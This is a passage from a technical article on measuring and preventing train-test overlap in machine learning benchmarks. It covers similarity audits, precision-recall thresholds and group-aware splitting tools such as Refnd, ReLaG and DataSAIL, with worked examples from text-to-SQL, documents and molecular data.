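Schema A has five distinct column names ("patient_id" occurs twice), and schema B also has five. They share none, so their index is 0/10 = 0. Schema C puts all of A's columns in one table, so the index for A and C is 5/5 = 1.

A *canonical form* ignores names. To build one, replace each column with its role or type: "key" if it identifies the row, "link" if it refers to another table's key, and otherwise "date", "text" or "number". Then sort these labels within each table, sort the tables by their labels, and number them:

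```
A: T1(date, key, link to T2), T2(date, key, text)
B: T1(date, key, link to T2), T2(date, key, text)
C: T1(date, date, key, number, text)
```

A and B are now identical, assuming a rule that treats dates and times as one type. The rule is needed because "start" probably includes an hour. In C, "patient_id" is a plain number because there is no patient table to link to.

| Pair | Jaccard index of column names | Same canonical form |
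|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | yes |
| A and C | 1 | no |
| B and C | 0 | no |

For the question "What are the birth dates of the patients admitted in May?", for example, the query in A must join two tables. The query in B has the same join under other names, while the query in C needs no join. A model trained on A has therefore seen the query form it needs for B and the vocabulary it needs for C. Anyone who presents a benchmark as a test of new schemas should report both kinds of overlap.

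Small schemas can also match by chance. A library database with authors(author_id, born, country) and books(book_id, author_id, published) has the same canonical form as A and B. A match between two schemas with thirty tables each would be much stronger evidence of a common origin.

Comparing whole forms can also miss a relation. If B gains the table payments(payment_id, appt_id, amount), its form as a whole no longer equals A's, but the Jaccard index of their sets of table forms is 2/3, which still shows the relation. None of these measures matches "dob" with "birth_date", because that requires comparing meanings.

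### Searching for neighbours

Comparing meanings or images usually involves embeddings, and comparing every pair closely would take too long. Larson and Leach used a fast filter first, then closely compared the pairs that passed it. They were looking for scans of the same page and for pages that share a template, such as two purchase orders on the same form. Perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar codes, misses many of these because of scanner noise and differences in the form entries.

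The first stage used CLIP, a model that turns images into embeddings, to pick the ten most similar training pages for each test page. The second stage matched distinctive points between the images in each pair and compared their recognised text. A pair counted as related if it had at least 100 matching points and a text similarity of at least 0.2. By this rule, 35.2 percent of the test pages had a related page in the training data. The share was 82 percent for specifications, which are mostly standard forms, and 2 percent for file folders.

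### Setting a threshold from judged pairs

Thresholds such as 100 points and 0.2 should come from pairs that people have judged. An auditor samples pairs across the whole range of similarity, and judges mark each one as related or unrelated without seeing its similarity score. The sample must include pairs with low scores, because otherwise nobody learns what the measure misses. For each possible threshold, the auditor then calculates precision, the share of flagged pairs that are truly related, and recall, the share of related pairs that the threshold flags. Suppose judges find 20 related pairs among 100 pairs of schemas:

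| Threshold | Pairs flagged | Related pairs among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 19 | 42% | 95% |

The 0.9 threshold suits an auditor who wants to prove that overlap exists, since every pair it flags is related. It is a poor basis for claiming that a benchmark is clean, because it misses 12 of the 20 related pairs. For that claim, the auditor should use 0.5 and have people remove the false alarms.

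Larson and Leach chose a rule with high precision so that their overlap figure would be defensible. They judged 1,528 pairs by hand, set aside 56 unclear ones, and found 403 true matches among the rest. The rule flagged no false pairs and found 82.9 percent of the true ones, so they treat 35.2 percent as a lower bound. Dividing by the recall gives a rough corrected estimate of 42 percent. This estimate is uncertain because the judged pairs all came from the CLIP filter, so the recall ignores any matches that CLIP missed. The recall is also measured per pair, whereas a test page counts as overlapping if any of its ten candidates passes.

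Whether a benchmark has "zero overlap" depends on the similarity threshold. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) searches children's medical images for near-copies. At a correlation of 0.98 or more, no test image has a near-copy in training, but at 0.95, 14 of the 624 test images need inspection. In *MS-AGG* (2026), on identifying molecules from their mass spectra, one pair of training and test sets has no molecules in common but has 24 percent near-overlap at a similarity of 0.95.

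A similarity of 0.95 also means different things in different measures, as eval-toolkit warns. The questions "Which customers have an invoice above 500 euros" and "Which customers have an invoice above 900 euros" differ in only one of 47 characters, so their character similarity is 0.98. Split into overlapping sequences of five words, the two questions contain six distinct sequences and share two of them, for a Jaccard index of 0.33. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) uses both measures and flags a question if the Jaccard index reaches 0.8 or the character similarity reaches 0.9. This rule would catch the pair, but an audit using only word sequences would miss it.

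*OmniVCBench* (2026), a cell biology benchmark, used an image hash to find 22,768 candidate pairs of matching training and test images. A stricter check left 45, and manual review confirmed none. The closest pair of paper titles had a similarity of 0.8896, just below the threshold of 0.90, so a reviewer checked that pair too and found two different studies. The paper therefore reports "no confirmed overlap", without claiming that none exists.

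### What the percentage counts

The same split can have almost no overlap or a great deal, depending on what the auditor counts. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) counts overlap in five ways in a dataset where a model judges how similar two sentences are in one respect, called the condition.

| What recurs in the training part | Share of the test side |
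|---|---|
| Both sentences with their condition | 0.042% |
| Both sentences | 0.38% |
| One sentence with its condition | 1.96% |
| One sentence | 27.08% |
| The condition | 40.75% |

A search for fully duplicated examples would have found only two. The repeated conditions may be harmless, because people will probably keep asking about the same few respects. Repeated sentences are harder to defend if the score is meant to measure performance on new text.

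The measured overlap also depends on what is counted. Spica's training set contains 68.4 percent of the samples in the Polaris test set but only 32 percent of its distinct image-caption pairs, because Polaris stores one entry per human rating and the duplicated pairs are the ones that many people rated. The 68.4 percent figure is the relevant one for the benchmark's score, which is calculated over ratings.

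An average can also hide the pattern of overlap. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) finds the most similar training example for each test example and averages these similarities. If a tenth of the test examples are exact copies of training examples and the rest have a similarity of 0.4, the average is 0.46, the same as if every test example had a similarity of 0.46. A model could recall answers only in the first case. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) likewise argues that a single statistic can hardly capture the different types of overlap.

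### Two audits that both found almost nothing

Two audits from 2026 show how much a near-zero overlap result depends on what the audit checks for. In *Finding the Right Tables and Columns*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a search model to find the parts of a database that a question needs. A language model wrote the training questions about the same databases that appear in the test. To check for leakage, Zeng and colleagues compared each test question with its most similar training question. They flagged the test question only if the two were near-duplicates (embedding similarity of at least 0.95 or character similarity of at least 0.9) and also shared more than half of their answer set, the tables or columns to be found. This flagged 2 of 2,147 questions in Spider and none in the other five settings.

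The rule shows that test questions did not leak into the training questions together with their answers. It would miss a training question that asked for the same columns in different words, and the instructions for writing the questions forbade naming any table or column. It also does not check the schemas, which overlap completely by design because the method is meant for companies that adapt a search model to their own databases.

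To test the model on databases it had not trained on, the team left one source at a time out of training. On BEAVER, a set of company databases, the model's first ten results before training contained an average of 12.5 percent of the right items (its recall) when it could search only sample rows. Training on all sources raised recall to 48.4 percent, and training on all except BEAVER raised it to 44.3. Across four such comparisons, leaving the source out lowered recall by up to 4.8 points and in one case raised it by 2.3. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on seeing the test schemas, which the count of 2 in 2,147 could not have shown.

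Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractRL*, built a system that repairs faulty tool calls. They compared its 426 training records with its 64 test records and counted each kind of overlap separately. They checked exact schemas (147 in training, 26 in the test), schema shapes, tool names (118 and 23), error patterns (392 and 61) and the sequence of repair operations, among others. All the overlap counts were zero. Hu and colleagues warn that finding no overlap of one kind does not rule out overlap of a kind they did not count.

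In their own table, for example, the count of shared repair sequences is zero, even though each test repair adds or replaces a single field and the training repairs use only the same two operations. The count can be zero only if the fingerprint includes more than the kind of operation, perhaps the field's location. No row counts the kinds of repair that the two parts share. Overlap in the kinds of repair is probably legitimate, since a repair system should practise the repairs it will have to make. The schema rows also count only exact matches after normalisation, so a schema with one additional field would count as new.

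If Zeng and colleagues had used the rows from *ContractRL*, they would have reported that every test schema occurs in training. Applying their own rule to the tool calls would not show whether the schemas overlap.

### Tests that look at scores

Some tests infer overlap from scores instead of searching for pairs. The simplest is to run a program that cannot generalise, such as the query-picking baseline for text-to-SQL or the lookups that Lewis and colleagues ran on question answering. A high score proves that recall is enough to answer many of the test questions, but not that better models answer them by recall. A low score doesn't rule out overlap, because a lookup finds only the kind of similarity it was designed to find. One that compares names would miss the similarity between schemas A and B.

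A related test gives a model only an example's source, or a fragment that should not be enough to predict its label. Larson and Leach trained a classifier using only features of the stamped numbers in RVL-CDIP, such as their position and first digits. It identified the category 69 percent of the time, against 6 percent for guessing. The file name alone, which usually contains the number, gave 68.8 percent. CLIP, given the whole page but not trained on the benchmark, reached 43.7 percent.

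These results show that the stamp reveals the category, but not how much a model gains from it. To measure that, Larson and Leach erased the stamps from the test pages. Seven image models lost 3 to 5 points, and Donut, a document model, fell from 95.2 to 84.2. Models that also trained on pages without stamps ended up at most 1 point below their original scores. The original models had learned to rely on the stamp, although models can do nearly as well without it.

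A model's failure on partial input doesn't prove that a dataset is clean. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever two sentences begin with the same letter. A model that sees only one sentence can't use this pattern, but a model that sees both can answer without understanding them. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, found such shortcuts in SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers had considered some examples "hard" because a model that saw only the second sentence failed on them. Such a model solved 15 percent of these examples when it was also given a few trivial patterns from the first sentence.

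Another test, *adversarial validation*, trains a classifier to tell training examples from test examples. If the classifier does better than guessing, the two parts must differ. *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems* (2020), from Uber, uses this to detect distribution shift. *Lightweight Boosting Models for User Response Prediction Using Adversarial Validation* (2023) trains one classifier per input field to find the fields that differ.

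A classifier that tries to tell training invoices from test invoices is more useful for checking a claim that the test suppliers are new than for detecting overlap. If it trains on some invoices from each part and cannot sort the rest, either the suppliers recur or their invoices have nothing that distinguishes them. In the invoice example, a random split gives an AUC near 0.5, the value for guessing, because every supplier is on both sides. A high AUC does not prove that the suppliers are new, because the classifier may only have noticed that the test invoices are from a later year.

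### Scores against distance

Distance-stratified scores show whether a model does worse on test examples that are less like its training data. The auditor measures each test example's similarity to its nearest training example, groups the test examples by similarity, and scores each group. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* does this for four models that predict how a protein and a small molecule, called a ligand, fit together. On 2,600 protein–ligand complexes, accuracy rose clearly with similarity to the training set.

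A second approach builds a series of splits with less and less overlap, then trains and tests a model on each one. *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* introduces Spectra, a tool for this, and treats an existing split as one point on the resulting curve of performance against overlap. One benchmark's split by protein family had 97 percent overlap, and a split by date used for protein–ligand structures had 76 percent. *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025), which uses Spectra on patient records, defines this overlap as the share of *training* samples similar to at least one test sample, so these percentages aren't comparable with the shares of test examples given above.

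The curve depends on how distance is measured. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) tests how well similarity to the training data predicts whether a model will succeed. A measure that compares whole complexes had an AUC of 0.77, and one that compares only the ligands had 0.69. This may explain why, in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, three models put 90 to 92 percent of 489 ligands in the right area of an enzyme, including ligands unlike those in training. An older docking program managed 80 percent. All these ligands bind the same enzyme, however, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would do on unfamiliar proteins.

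As with the question-answering datasets, the examples unlike the training data may simply be harder. Larson and Leach checked this with models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP. On only the test pages without a detected relative in training, the models trained on the benchmark scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower. The scores of five untrained image models and one text classifier changed by −0.6 to +1.4 points, so the remaining pages were not harder for them. The check was less conclusive for four language models that read only the text, whose scores changed by −2.6 to +0.3 points.

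Retraining a model without the duplicates gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained two caption-scoring models, Pearl and DENEB, with and without the duplicated samples. They compared the drop in score on duplicated test samples with the drop on test samples whose images were new, because removing training data can weaken a model everywhere. Removing the duplicates lowered Pearl's rank correlation with human ratings (times 100) by 6.4 points on the duplicated samples and 1.2 points on those with new images. The difference of 5.2 points is consistent with memorisation, and it grew with each pass over the training data. For DENEB, the difference was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, although its training set contained half of the same test samples.

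Spica stores a duplicated pair about six times, once per rating, while DENEB's training set stores it once, which explains part of the contrast. The effect also depends on the type of model. In a further experiment on identical duplicates, a linear model gained 2.1 points from having seen them, and a small neural network gained 8.4. An audit can therefore establish that 68.4 percent of a test set occurs in training, but finding how much that overlap raises a particular model's score requires an experiment on that model.

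## How is a split built that keeps related examples together?

If an audit finds related examples on both sides of a split, a group-disjoint split fixes the problem by keeping each group entirely on one side. This is quick to build if a column records the group. For the 5,000 invoices, a developer picks eight of the 40 suppliers at random and puts all their invoices in the test set. The split is rarely exactly 80/20, because suppliers differ in size. A supplier that sent 2,000 invoices would make the test set far too large, but reserving it for training would mean testing only on smaller suppliers.

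### Several identifiers at once

Suppose the program should also work for new customers. Invoice A goes from supplier 17 to customer 203, invoice B from supplier 17 to customer 88, and invoice C from supplier 4 to customer 88. A and B share a supplier, and B and C share a customer, so all three must go in the same part of the split, even though A and C share neither.

The general method is to treat each example as a node in a graph, link any two that share an identifier, and find the *connected components*. A connected component is a set of nodes that are all connected by paths of links, with no links to nodes outside the set. A program can start with each example in its own component, merge any components that share an identifier, and then assign each finished component to one part of the split.

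Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, used this method for a benchmark of agents that store notes from earlier conversations. They started with existing records of customer-service tasks, each with a task number. Splitting these records by task number alone would have left six airline identifiers and 71 retail identifiers, for users, reservations or orders, on both sides of the split. They instead linked records that shared a task, user, customer, reservation, order, account, phone number or email address, and kept each connected group in one part of the split. They built seven pairs of test cases from each of 50 records, 350 pairs in total, and kept each pair in the same part as its record.

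Zhan and colleagues left out simulator constants and generic example identities when they drew the links. Such values can ruin a component split. If the billing software writes customer number 0 for every cash sale, linking on that number joins nearly all the suppliers into one component, even though the cash customers are unrelated.

### Eight tables and a chain

When nobody has recorded the groups, a developer can infer them from a similarity graph. Each node is an example, and a link joins any two examples whose similarity exceeds a threshold τ. The developer can set τ using judged pairs, as in an audit. Each connected component then serves as a group.

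Take eight tables from company databases, numbered 1 to 8. Suppose the measure links 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7. The components are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7} and {8}, and any of them can go to the test part without leaving a link across the split. Now suppose a slightly lower threshold adds two links, 3–4 and 5–6:

```
Before:  1–2–3   4–5   6–7   8
After:   1–2–3–4–5–6–7       8
```

Two links have chained seven tables together, so any group-disjoint split must put those seven on one side and the one remaining table on the other. Chains form because two tables can each resemble a third without resembling each other. For example, table 1 may list customers, table 3 customers with their delivery addresses, table 4 only addresses, and table 7 warehouses. Each of these tables resembles the next, but tables 1 and 7 have almost nothing in common.

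Raising τ again might remove the two troublesome links, but in a large dataset it would also separate some true relatives. The alternative is to cut the chain and give up some data. Cutting between 5 and 6 gives a test part of {6, 7}, but the link 5–6 crosses the split. Dropping table 5 removes that link and leaves {1, 2, 3, 4, 8} for training. This loses one table in eight. A test part of {4, 5} would lose two tables, 3 and 6, because both of its ends have links to training.

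After the cut, no training table's similarity to any test table exceeds the threshold. The two sets may still be related, depending on why the tables were linked. If all seven tables are successive revisions of one original, tables 1 to 4 are still distant ancestors of the test tables. If the 3–4 and 5–6 links were chance resemblances, the split is sound and table 5 was dropped unnecessarily. The graph cannot distinguish these cases.

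### Refnd, from neighbours to communities

Refnd, the splitting software by Lavertu and colleagues, automates this procedure. It first builds the similarity graph without comparing every pair, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the dataset's size. Their test dataset of 11,059 peptides (short chains of amino acids) has 61 million pairs.

Refnd uses a search method called Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW), which arranges the items in layers. The bottom layer holds every item, with links to some of its neighbours, and each higher layer holds far fewer items. To place a new item, the program starts at the top, moves to the neighbour closest to it, and drops down a layer when it can get no closer. Ordinary HNSW caps the number of neighbours it stores per item, so a peptide with hundreds of relatives would lose most of its links. Refnd therefore keeps a separate list of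 the links it finds during the search, and it does not discard any candidate within the threshold. The search is still approximate and can miss a few links.

Next, Refnd can divide large components into *communities*, regions of the graph with many links inside and few links out. It finds them with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for the purpose. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *ReLaG*, a successor to Refnd, spell out a score that makes the idea precise. The algorithm looks for the division into communities c with the highest value of

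Σ_c [ e_c − γ · n_c(n_c − 1)/2 ]

where e_c is the number of links inside a community, n_c is its number of members, and γ is the chance that two unrelated items have a link. They estimate γ from data without real relatives, for instance by shuffling the amino acids within each sequence.

Joining two communities with a and b members and m links between them changes the score by m − γ·a·b, so it raises the score only if the share of linked pairs between them exceeds γ. For example, two families of four tables might have every pair inside a family linked, but only one of the 16 possible pairs between the families. With γ = 0.1, joining them changes the score by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the families stay apart, whereas connected components would have merged them. The chain of seven tables has no dense regions, so the score does little to identify a good place to cut, and the choice of 5–6 above was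 based on the size of the test part.

Communities may still have links across the split, as 5 and 6 did. Refnd's optional last step deletes every training item with a link to a test item. Lavertu and colleagues expect this to remove few items, because communities have few links to the outside. But in their peptide experiment, the three parts together averaged about 8,870 peptides, so roughly a fifth of the data was gone.

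### The peptide experiment

The task was to predict how strongly a peptide acts against the bacterium *E. coli*, measured by the lowest concentration that stops the bacterium from growing. Lavertu and colleagues used a protein language model, without retraining it, to turn each sequence into 960 numbers. They then trained a linear model and a small neural network on those numbers under three splits. The first was random, and the second used MMseqs2, a widely used program that groups similar sequences quickly by taking shortcuts. The third used Refnd with its deletion step. The MMseqs2 and Refnd splits were both meant to keep sequences together if at least half of their amino acids matched. To rule out an effect of dataset size, the team cut the other two training sets to the size of Refnd's.

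The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured strength, averaged over ten repeats with different splits.

| Split | Linear model | Neural network | Lead of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 | +0.065 |
| MMseqs2 | 0.553 | 0.575 | +0.022 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 | −0.011 |

For both models, random splits gave the highest score and Refnd the lowest in all ten repeats. MMseqs2 scores fell in between because its shortcuts put some similar peptides in different clusters, and a substantial share of its test peptides still matched a training peptide above the 50 percent limit. The network scored slightly lower under Refnd, but the difference was well within the spread between repeats, so it is reasonable to treat the two models as tied. A developer who looked only at the random split would have chosen the network and expected a real advantage from it.

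Lavertu and colleagues attribute the lost lead to the network's use of familiar peptide families, but another of their results fits this explanation only partly. They scored the test peptides from one random split, grouped by distance from the training set. On the 1,494 peptides with a training relative of at least 80 percent identity, the network led by 0.729 to 0.631, which supports the explanation. On the 231 peptides whose nearest relative had at most 50 percent identity, it still led by 0.498 to 0.448. That second lead could be noise, since it comes from only 231 peptides in a single split. Or the network may have learned something useful beyond the families, which it could no longer learn once Refnd had removed so many of the peptides near the test set.

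The experiment also does not prove that 0.51 is closer to the truth than 0.66, since there were no later measurements to compare with. The work on ReLaG made that comparison with artificial data. In each of 100 repeats, a program generated two datasets of 15,000 peptides in 1,000 families, each descended from a random ancestor by repeated mutation. The team split one dataset and kept the other as the "production" data that a model would meet in use. Under a random split, the test correlation was 0.86, but the same models reached only 0.74 on the production data. Under ReLaG and two other group-aware methods, Hestia and DataSAIL, the test and production scores differed by an average of 0.005 or less.

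This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. But the generator follows the same two-step group model that ReLaG uses to derive its split, and the production peptides came from new families by design. For real data, someone has to decide how different the new cases will be, and that decision sets the threshold τ. If unlabelled examples from the intended use are available, ReLaG can set τ by comparing their distances to the training data with the distances among the training groups.

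ReLaG also runs much faster than the older methods. On 3.1 million peptides, it finished in 1.7 hours, while Hestia, which compares all pairs, would have needed an estimated two weeks.

### Splitting as an optimisation problem

Refnd finds the groups and lets the sizes of the parts follow. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, start from the sizes. The user of their software asks for, say, 80 percent training and 20 percent test, within a tolerance, and DataSAIL looks for the assignment with the smallest leakage

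L = Σ sim(x, x′), summed over all pairs x, x′ that lie in different parts.

With the eight chained tables, there are 28 ways to choose two for the test part. If each link counts as 1 and everything else as 0, four choices cut only one link (L = 1): {6, 7}, {7, 8}, {1, 2} and {1, 8}. Every other choice cuts at least two. With real similarities the four would not tie, and the program would choose the one that cuts the weakest link. It keeps table 5 in training and leaves some similarity between the training and test parts.

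Trying every possible split becomes impossible as the dataset grows. Joeres and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. DataSAIL therefore groups the data into a fixed number of clusters, 50 in most of their experiments, then passes them to a standard solver for integer programs, which are optimisation problems with whole-number choices. On a dataset of toxic molecules, about 50 clusters gave good splits, and using more than 150 gave no improvement.

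A user can also require each part to have the same mix of classes. This matters when similar examples tend to have the same label. Without the requirement, the split with the least leakage may put most of the active molecules in training and most of the inactive ones in the test set, which would lower the score for reasons unrelated to new chemistry.

Minimising the total similarity between training and test data does not limit how similar any one pair can be. A test molecule with one near-duplicate in training and no resemblance to the thousands of other training molecules adds little to the total, but a model can answer it from memory. In the artificial peptide data, 46.5 percent of DataSAIL's test peptides still had a training peptide within the threshold, compared with 1.9 percent for ReLaG and 98.4 percent for a random split. But DataSAIL's test score matched the production score as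 closely as the others did, so at least in that experiment, the count of near neighbours overstated the effect of the overlap.

Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026), in *Addendum*, compared DataSAIL's splits with those supplied with various datasets, using the share of all similarity that falls between parts. A random 80/10/10 split places 34 percent of pairs in different parts, so it scores about 0.33. DataSAIL's scores were lower on all 14 datasets of MoleculeNet, a standard collection for predicting the properties of molecules. Some gains were large (0.323 to 0.141) and others slight (0.335 to 0.314). A slight gain may mean little. If DataSAIL had the 10 percent tolerance on part sizes that the team used in 2025, it could have made the validation and test parts slightly smaller, and a random split with parts of those sizes would also score about 0.31. The measure also favours DataSAIL,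 which is designed to minimise it, but on PINDER, a collection of protein pairs, the supplied split scored lower (0.007) than DataSAIL's (0.014).

Steshin (2023), in *Lo-Hi*, makes the opposite trade-off and deletes examples so that no link remains between the parts. His benchmark has one task for each of two stages of drug discovery: hit identification, the search for a first active compound, and lead optimisation, the improvement of a known one. For hit identification, he treats the split as a "balanced vertex minimum k-cut", which deletes as few nodes as possible so that the rest fall into k parts of suitable size with no links between them. Dropping table 5 solved a problem of this kind, with k = 2 and one deletion. Finding such a split can take a long time to compute. When Joeres and colleagues timed the tools on MoleculeNet, Lo-Hi's splitter had not finished one dataset after 12 hours.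 DataSAIL finished every dataset, though it was slower on the others.

### Examples that are pairs

Many examples join two things, such as a drug and a protein, or a question and a database. Drug-protein data form a grid with a row for each drug, a column for each protein and a measurement in some of the cells. Joeres and colleagues name splits by whether they keep only identical items (I) or also similar ones (S) from appearing in both training and test data, and whether they do this for one member of the pair (1) or both (2).

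| Split | What is new in the test | Pairs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Only the combination of drug and protein | None |
| I1, by drug | The drug | None |
| S1, by drug | The drug and its close relatives | None |
| I2 | The drug and the protein | Those that mix a training item with a test item |
| S2 | Both, and the close relatives of both | Those that mix a training item with a test item |

An I1 split by drug is often called a cold-drug split. *Rethinking the generalization of drug target affinity prediction algorithms* (2025) explains this term and the split by scaffold.

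Holding out both drugs and proteins leaves many measurements unused. Suppose 80 percent of the drugs and 80 percent of the proteins go to training, and measurements are spread evenly over the grid. Then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the pairs have both members in training, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent have both in the test set. The other 32 percent combine a training drug with a test protein or the reverse, and DataSAIL discards them. Adding a validation set, with a 70/10/20 split, raises the loss to 46 percent. A developer can instead leave the mixed pairs out of training and score them separately, since a training drug with a test protein is a fair test of new proteins. One trained model then gets separate scores for new drugs, new proteins, and pairs where both are new.

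Text-to-SQL has the same structure, since each example pairs a query template with a database. Spider's split holds out only the databases. Holding out both would mean discarding examples that combine a training template with a test database, or the reverse. A few very common templates would also make the split sizes hard to control. In WikiSQL, whichever part received the most common pattern would contain more than half of the data.

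### Which side the model relies on

When each example is a pair, splitting by one side at a time can show which side a model's score depends on. *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* (Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina, 2026) does this for models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a given small molecule. The standard dataset has 12,010 enzymes but only 1,354 molecules. Its usual split keeps test enzymes at most 80 percent identical to any in training but does not separate the molecules, so most test pairs contain a molecule seen in training. The table gives the AUC of four published models retrained under each split.

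| Split | ESP | ProSmith | FusionESP | OmniESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual split | 0.930 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.944 |
| New enzymes (I1) | 0.937 | 0.957 | 0.968 | 0.946 |
| New enzyme families (S1) | 0.887 | 0.889 | 0.912 | 0.876 |
| New molecules (I1) | 0.565 | 0.792 | 0.724 | 0.587 |
| New molecule families (S1) | 0.548 | 0.555 | 0.550 | 0.561 |
| Both families new (S2) | 0.516 | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.545 |

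The models scored 4 to 7 points lower on new enzyme families. On new molecule families, they scored close to chance, and only slightly lower when the enzymes were new as well. On the S2 split, always predicting "no" gave 73.3 percent accuracy, higher than any of the four models.

The S2 split discards many pairs, which alone could have weakened the models. Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues therefore applied the usual splitting method to only the pairs S2 had kept. The models scored between 0.892 and 0.944, so the smaller dataset did not cause the weaker results under S2.

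The dataset's negative examples complicate the result. Nobody has collected a large set of pairs known not to interact, so for each real pair the dataset's creators picked three molecules that closely resemble the true one and labelled them as non-interacting. Some of these labels may be wrong, and a model that has correctly learned that similar molecules behave alike loses points on them. The near-chance scores are therefore strong evidence that the models depend on familiar molecules, but weaker evidence that they have learned nothing that applies to new ones.

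### When the test set is already fixed

When a field has used the same test set for years, changing it would make new results incomparable with older ones, so the split can only be fixed by removing training examples, as in Refnd's last step. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that predict how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. Developers usually train such models on PDBbind, a database of measured protein–molecule complexes, and test them on the CASF benchmark, whose 2016 version has 285 complexes.

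Graber and colleagues compared every training complex with every test complex by the shape of the protein, the structure of the molecule and its position in the protein. They counted two complexes as close matches only if their measured binding strengths also agreed to within a factor of ten (one unit on the logarithmic scale). Of the CASF complexes, 49 percent had a close match in PDBbind. They removed the matching training complexes, along with any whose molecule was nearly identical to one in the test set and had a similar binding strength. This removed 711 complexes, or 4 percent of the training data.

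The team also reduced repetition within the training data, which inflated validation scores and seemed to encourage memorising. They linked near-identical training complexes, deleted the one with the most links, and repeated this until no links remained. This removed another 1,451 complexes. The result is called PDBbind CleanSplit.

They then retrained models on the old and the new training data and tested them on the same 285 complexes. The scores are typical errors (root mean squared error) in the logarithmic units, so lower is better.

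- Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018, went from 1.05 to 1.48. On the original data it had beaten every published model with a score on the full benchmark.
- GEMS, the team's own model, went from 1.22 to 1.31.
- A simple search that averages the binding strengths of the five most similar training complexes went from 1.52 to 1.65.

GenScore, a more recent model, lost less performance than Pafnucy and ended at 1.36. Pafnucy had been well ahead of GEMS but finished behind both GEMS and GenScore, so the overlap had changed the ranking as well as the scores. The comparison favors GEMS, because the team substantially reworked its design after poor first results on CleanSplit, while Pafnucy and GenScore kept their published designs.

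The rule about binding strength also makes CleanSplit harsher than a split on structure alone. A training complex that resembles a test complex stays in the training data if their binding strengths differ by more than one unit. Graber and colleagues kept these complexes because small changes that sharply alter binding are informative. But this means a model that memorises loses the similar complexes that would have helped it and still trains on those that mislead it. Some of Pafnucy's drop in performance may therefore come from the misleading complexes, not only from the absence of helpful ones.

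Testing on only the 144 complexes that never had a close match in PDBbind largely avoids this difficulty, because deleting lookalikes hardly affects them. On these complexes, GEMS had an error of 1.48 after training on the original data and a lower error of 1.37 after training on CleanSplit, even though CleanSplit is about 12 percent smaller. The error of 1.22 on the whole benchmark had hidden the weaker result on unfamiliar complexes.

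## Which conditions should be held out, and when is a strict split misleading?

Splitting software can keep any groups apart, but the developer chooses the groups according to the use that the score should predict. Saeb and colleagues say that in medicine, the validation data should have the same relationship to the training data as the data in the clinic will have. In practice, the developer identifies the intended use, lists what will be new in it, and holds out only those things.

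The last condition is easy to forget. Suppose the invoice firm takes on a new supplier every month, always from the same country. New suppliers bring new layouts, so the test set should consist of suppliers that don't appear in the training data. Language, currency and tax rules will stay the same. If the developer trained on English invoices and tested on German ones, the score would fall because of a change the firm will never face, and the firm might reject a program that would have worked well.

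### From the claim to the split

| Claim | What will be new | What goes wholly into the test part | What both parts may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on new patients at these hospitals | The patient | All records of each test patient | Hospitals, machines, staff |
| Works at a new hospital | The hospital and its patients | All records from each test hospital | The disease and the national record format |
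| Still works next year | The date | Everything after a cut-off date | Patients, customers and products that carry over |
| Works on data from a new source | The source, with its wording and way of collecting | Everything from that source, including sister datasets under other names | The task and the meaning of the labels |
| Reads a new institution's documents | The institution and most of its templates | All its documents | Standard templates, as often as new clients will use them |

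The last column needs as much thought as the others. A hospital will see some of this year's patients again next year, so a test for next year that excluded them would leave out part of the real workload. Baygin and colleagues note that patient-disjoint splits estimate performance on new groups from a similar population, so they give little information about performance at a hospital with very different patients. If the hospital and the year will both be new, the test set needs a new hospital and a new year, and the developer loses data in the same way as with new drugs and new proteins.

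Many uses mix old and new. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends at least three test parts for bank statements, invoices and similar papers: new documents on known templates, documents from institutions or templates absent from training, and documents from a later period or another scanning process. To get one number, the developer weights each part by its share of the expected work. Say the invoice program finds the right amount on 96 percent of invoices from known suppliers and 80 percent from new ones, and one invoice in ten will come from a new supplier. The expected accuracy is then

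0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 80 = 94.4 percent

A random split alone would have given 96, and a supplier-disjoint split 80. If the future shares are unknown, Lonkar advises reporting each part separately instead of inventing a mixture.

Lonkar's paper is a proposal without measurements, and one of its rules is too broad. Lonkar recommends splitting by the highest practical unit that keeps related examples together, which might be a customer, a template family or a whole period. But if a firm will keep reading the same customers' statements, holding out customers tests for a problem the firm doesn't have. His three separate parts avoid this error because the developer can compare the scores for known and new templates. He also warns that once a developer has adapted the system with samples from a test institution, those samples no longer test anything new.

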